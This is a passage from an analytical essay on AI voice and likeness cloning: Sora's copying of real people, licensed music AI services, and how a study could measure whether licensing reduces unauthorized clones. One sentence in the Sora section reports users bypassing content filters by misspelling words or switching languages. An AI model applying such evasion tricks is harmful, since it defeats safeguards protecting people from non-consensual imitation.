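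The difference between living and dead celebrities is the closest thing to a comparison group in any of these cases. It suggests that people will copy someone freely if the software allows it by default. But we can't credit licensing with protecting living celebrities, because OpenAI's rule applied to them whether or not they were willing to give anyone permission.

Some Sora users objected to copying people without consent. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 254 comments on 41 videos and found many users discouraging others from misusing real people's images. This counts slightly against the argument that permitted clones make every kind of copying seem acceptable. But other users shared ways to get forbidden requests past the filters, such as misspelling words or writing in another language.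 The sample included only videos with at least ten comments, and comments can't show how many videos copied someone without permission.

OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it would close Sora. The app had caused alarm in Hollywood (AP, 2026), but a spokesperson attributed the closure to growing demand for computing power and a shift towards research for robotics, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a great deal of computing power. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives closing dates of April 26 for the app and website and September 24 for the service that let other companies build on the model.

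New unauthorized videos from Sora would therefore have stopped for reasons unrelated to consent. They may have become rarer before the closure, since iAfrica reports that downloads of Sora peaked at about 3.3 million in November 2025. People who wanted to imitate someone could also switch to another video model.

### Record companies let artists opt in

Music fans may soon be able to use a star's voice legally for a few dollars a month, but the main services haven't opened yet. Universal Music Group and Udio (2025) settled a copyright lawsuit on October 30, 2025, and announced a licensed AI music service for 2026. Warner also settled with Udio, according to Music Week's *Warner Music Group signs AI licensing agreement with Udio*.

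Complete Music Update reports that Universal's chief executive promised to get an artist's specific consent before AI imitates their voice. Fans will be able to swap in the voices of artists who take part, but a source close to the deal said they won't be able to export their songs, according to Radio X. An export ban should keep the spillover rate down by stopping licensed clones from spreading to other sites. But it will also put off fans who want to post a song on TikTok or YouTube, and they can keep using unlicensed tools.

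In September 2026 Universal made a deal with ElevenLabs for a second platform, to offer remixes, mashups and "personalized vocal experiences" from artists who opt in. The platform had no name or release date, and Udio's service was still in development, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026). The song generator Suno released a model that week using licensed songs from Warner and BMG, but a licence to train on songs doesn't necessarily let users clone the singers.

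Spotify plans to launch a tool for AI covers and remixes in early 2027, at perhaps $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify's AI Remix Tool* (2026) reports that artists who distribute through Believe or TuneCore can opt in and earn royalties. A month's subscription would cost about as much as the one birthday clip in the earlier example. The subscription would also cover the kind of song that TuneCore rejected when fans made it with Grimes's voice. Some remixes will keep the singer's own recording, so not every use of the tool will involve a digital replica.

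Angelo (2026), in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, describes such deals partly as a bet that fans who play with the technology will find it less mysterious. Critics of licensing expect this too, and fear it.

Researchers can still measure copying before these services open, but the figures published so far won't be enough. Sony Music claims to have removed more than 135,000 tracks that impersonated real artists, according to *AI Deepfakes Are Flooding Music Streaming Platforms* (2026), from the podcast Audionautic. That number depends on how hard Sony looked, and it doesn't separate artists who license their voices from artists who refuse.

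Even with good figures, it would be hard to tell whether licensing reduced copying on Udio. The deals that will bring in licensed voices also ended lawsuits, so fear of being sued again could explain any later fall in copying just as well as the licences could.

### What a raw count leaves out

Suppose that in January there are 100 unauthorized clones of stars who are about to join a marketplace and 100 of similar stars who aren't. A year later there are 160 unauthorized clones of the licensed stars and 200 of the others. Copying of the licensed stars has risen by 60%, but if their clones would otherwise have doubled too, there would have been 200, so licensing reduced the number by 20%. If the stars sold 50 licences that year, the 40 fewer clones mean that *d* exceeded *s* by 0.8.

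A falling count can mislead in the same way. If a large website deleted many models, clones of unlicensed stars might fall from 100 to 50. If clones of licensed stars fell only from 100 to 60, that would be a bad sign, because licensed stars would have 20% more clones than expected.

Comparing the two groups works only if researchers search equally hard for both. Many licensed stars will have an agent or a monitoring company looking for clones, and this extra searching alone could reverse the result. In the table, searchers find half of all clones at first. A year later, they find 80% of the licensed stars' clones but still half of the others'.

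| Group | Clones in January | Found in January | Clones a year later | Found a year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed stars | 100 | 50 | 160 | 128 |
| Unlicensed stars | 100 | 50 | 200 | 100 |

From the clones they found, the researchers would conclude that licensing had increased copying by 28%, when it had actually reduced copying by 20%.

Licensing could also affect stars who don't take part. Copiers might switch from licensed stars to unlicensed ones, or come to see all copying as normal. Suppose that without a marketplace each group would have ended the year with 180 clones, and that the marketplace lowered the licensed group's total to 160 and raised the unlicensed group's to 200. Comparing the two groups would show a 20% reduction, although there would be 360 clones either way.

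### A study that could measure the effect

Because people join marketplaces at different times, researchers could compare singers who join in March with similar singers who join in September, counting clones of both groups in the months between. Later joiners make a better comparison than people who never join, because they too chose to sell their voices. If researchers had to use people who never joined, they would need to match them to joiners by profession, fame, gender and how fast clones of them had been increasing.

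A marketplace could make the study much stronger by admitting applicants in random order. If 1,000 singers applied to a service like Spotify's and it admitted half six months before the rest, the two groups should differ only by chance. The service could also admit 20% of applicants at first in some musical genres and 80% in others, again at random. If clones of singers who were still waiting increased faster in the 80% genres, licensing would probably be encouraging people to copy singers who had not joined.

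The researchers should count commercial copies, fan work, fraud, political deception and sexual images separately, and use the marketplace's records to exclude licensed copies. If licensing works by attracting customers, it should reduce commercial copies and perhaps fan songs, but hardly affect sexual images. If sexual images fell just as fast, the researchers should suspect another cause, such as a new law or a large website's closure.

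The researchers would search equally hard for everyone by using the same software on the same sites on the same days, instead of relying on performers' complaints. They would save each clone as soon as they found it, since otherwise quick removals would look like a fall in copying. People would have to check the matches, because software often confuses trained voices, and the checkers shouldn't know who had joined. The team could also post test clones of volunteers from each group and measure what share the searchers found.

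### Why nobody has done it

Such a study would need a lot of performers. Suppose they have an average of ten unauthorized clones each a year, with a standard deviation of 20 because a few stars have far more than everyone else. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect. A 20% fall would be two clones a person, so each group would need 16 × (20 ÷ 2)², or 1,600 people. If the researchers adjusted for each person's count from the year before, and the two years' counts had a correlation of 0.8, about 580 people in each group would be enough.

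ElevenLabs' Iconic Marketplace has far too few voices for this. The company's Voice Library has more than enough sellers, but most of the imitation counts would be zero because few imitators want an unknown narrator. The new music services could be the first to offer enough singers whom fans already copy.

People may also join a marketplace because copying has surged. Suppose somebody normally makes ten clones of an actor each month but makes 50 after a new film comes out, and the actor joins in response. If the number then drops back to ten, the licence will appear to have cut copying by 80% when it may have had no effect. If copying keeps rising because the film is still becoming more popular, the licence will seem to have increased it. Admitting applicants in random order would solve this problem, because those already admitted and those still waiting would both include people who had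 applied after a surge.

Performers who join a licensing marketplace may hire a lawyer or a monitoring company at the same time, and news of the deal may give fans the idea of cloning them. Researchers can ask about lawyers and monitoring, and if the marketplace agreed, they could estimate the effect of publicity by having some performers join without an announcement.

Clones that people make but never post are the hardest to count. Anonymous surveys would catch some private copying, and counts of model downloads would give a rougher estimate. YouTube's removal data wouldn't help, because it shows only how often people object. If licensing led fans to keep their unauthorized clones private instead of giving them up, a study of public websites would wrongly record a fall in copying.
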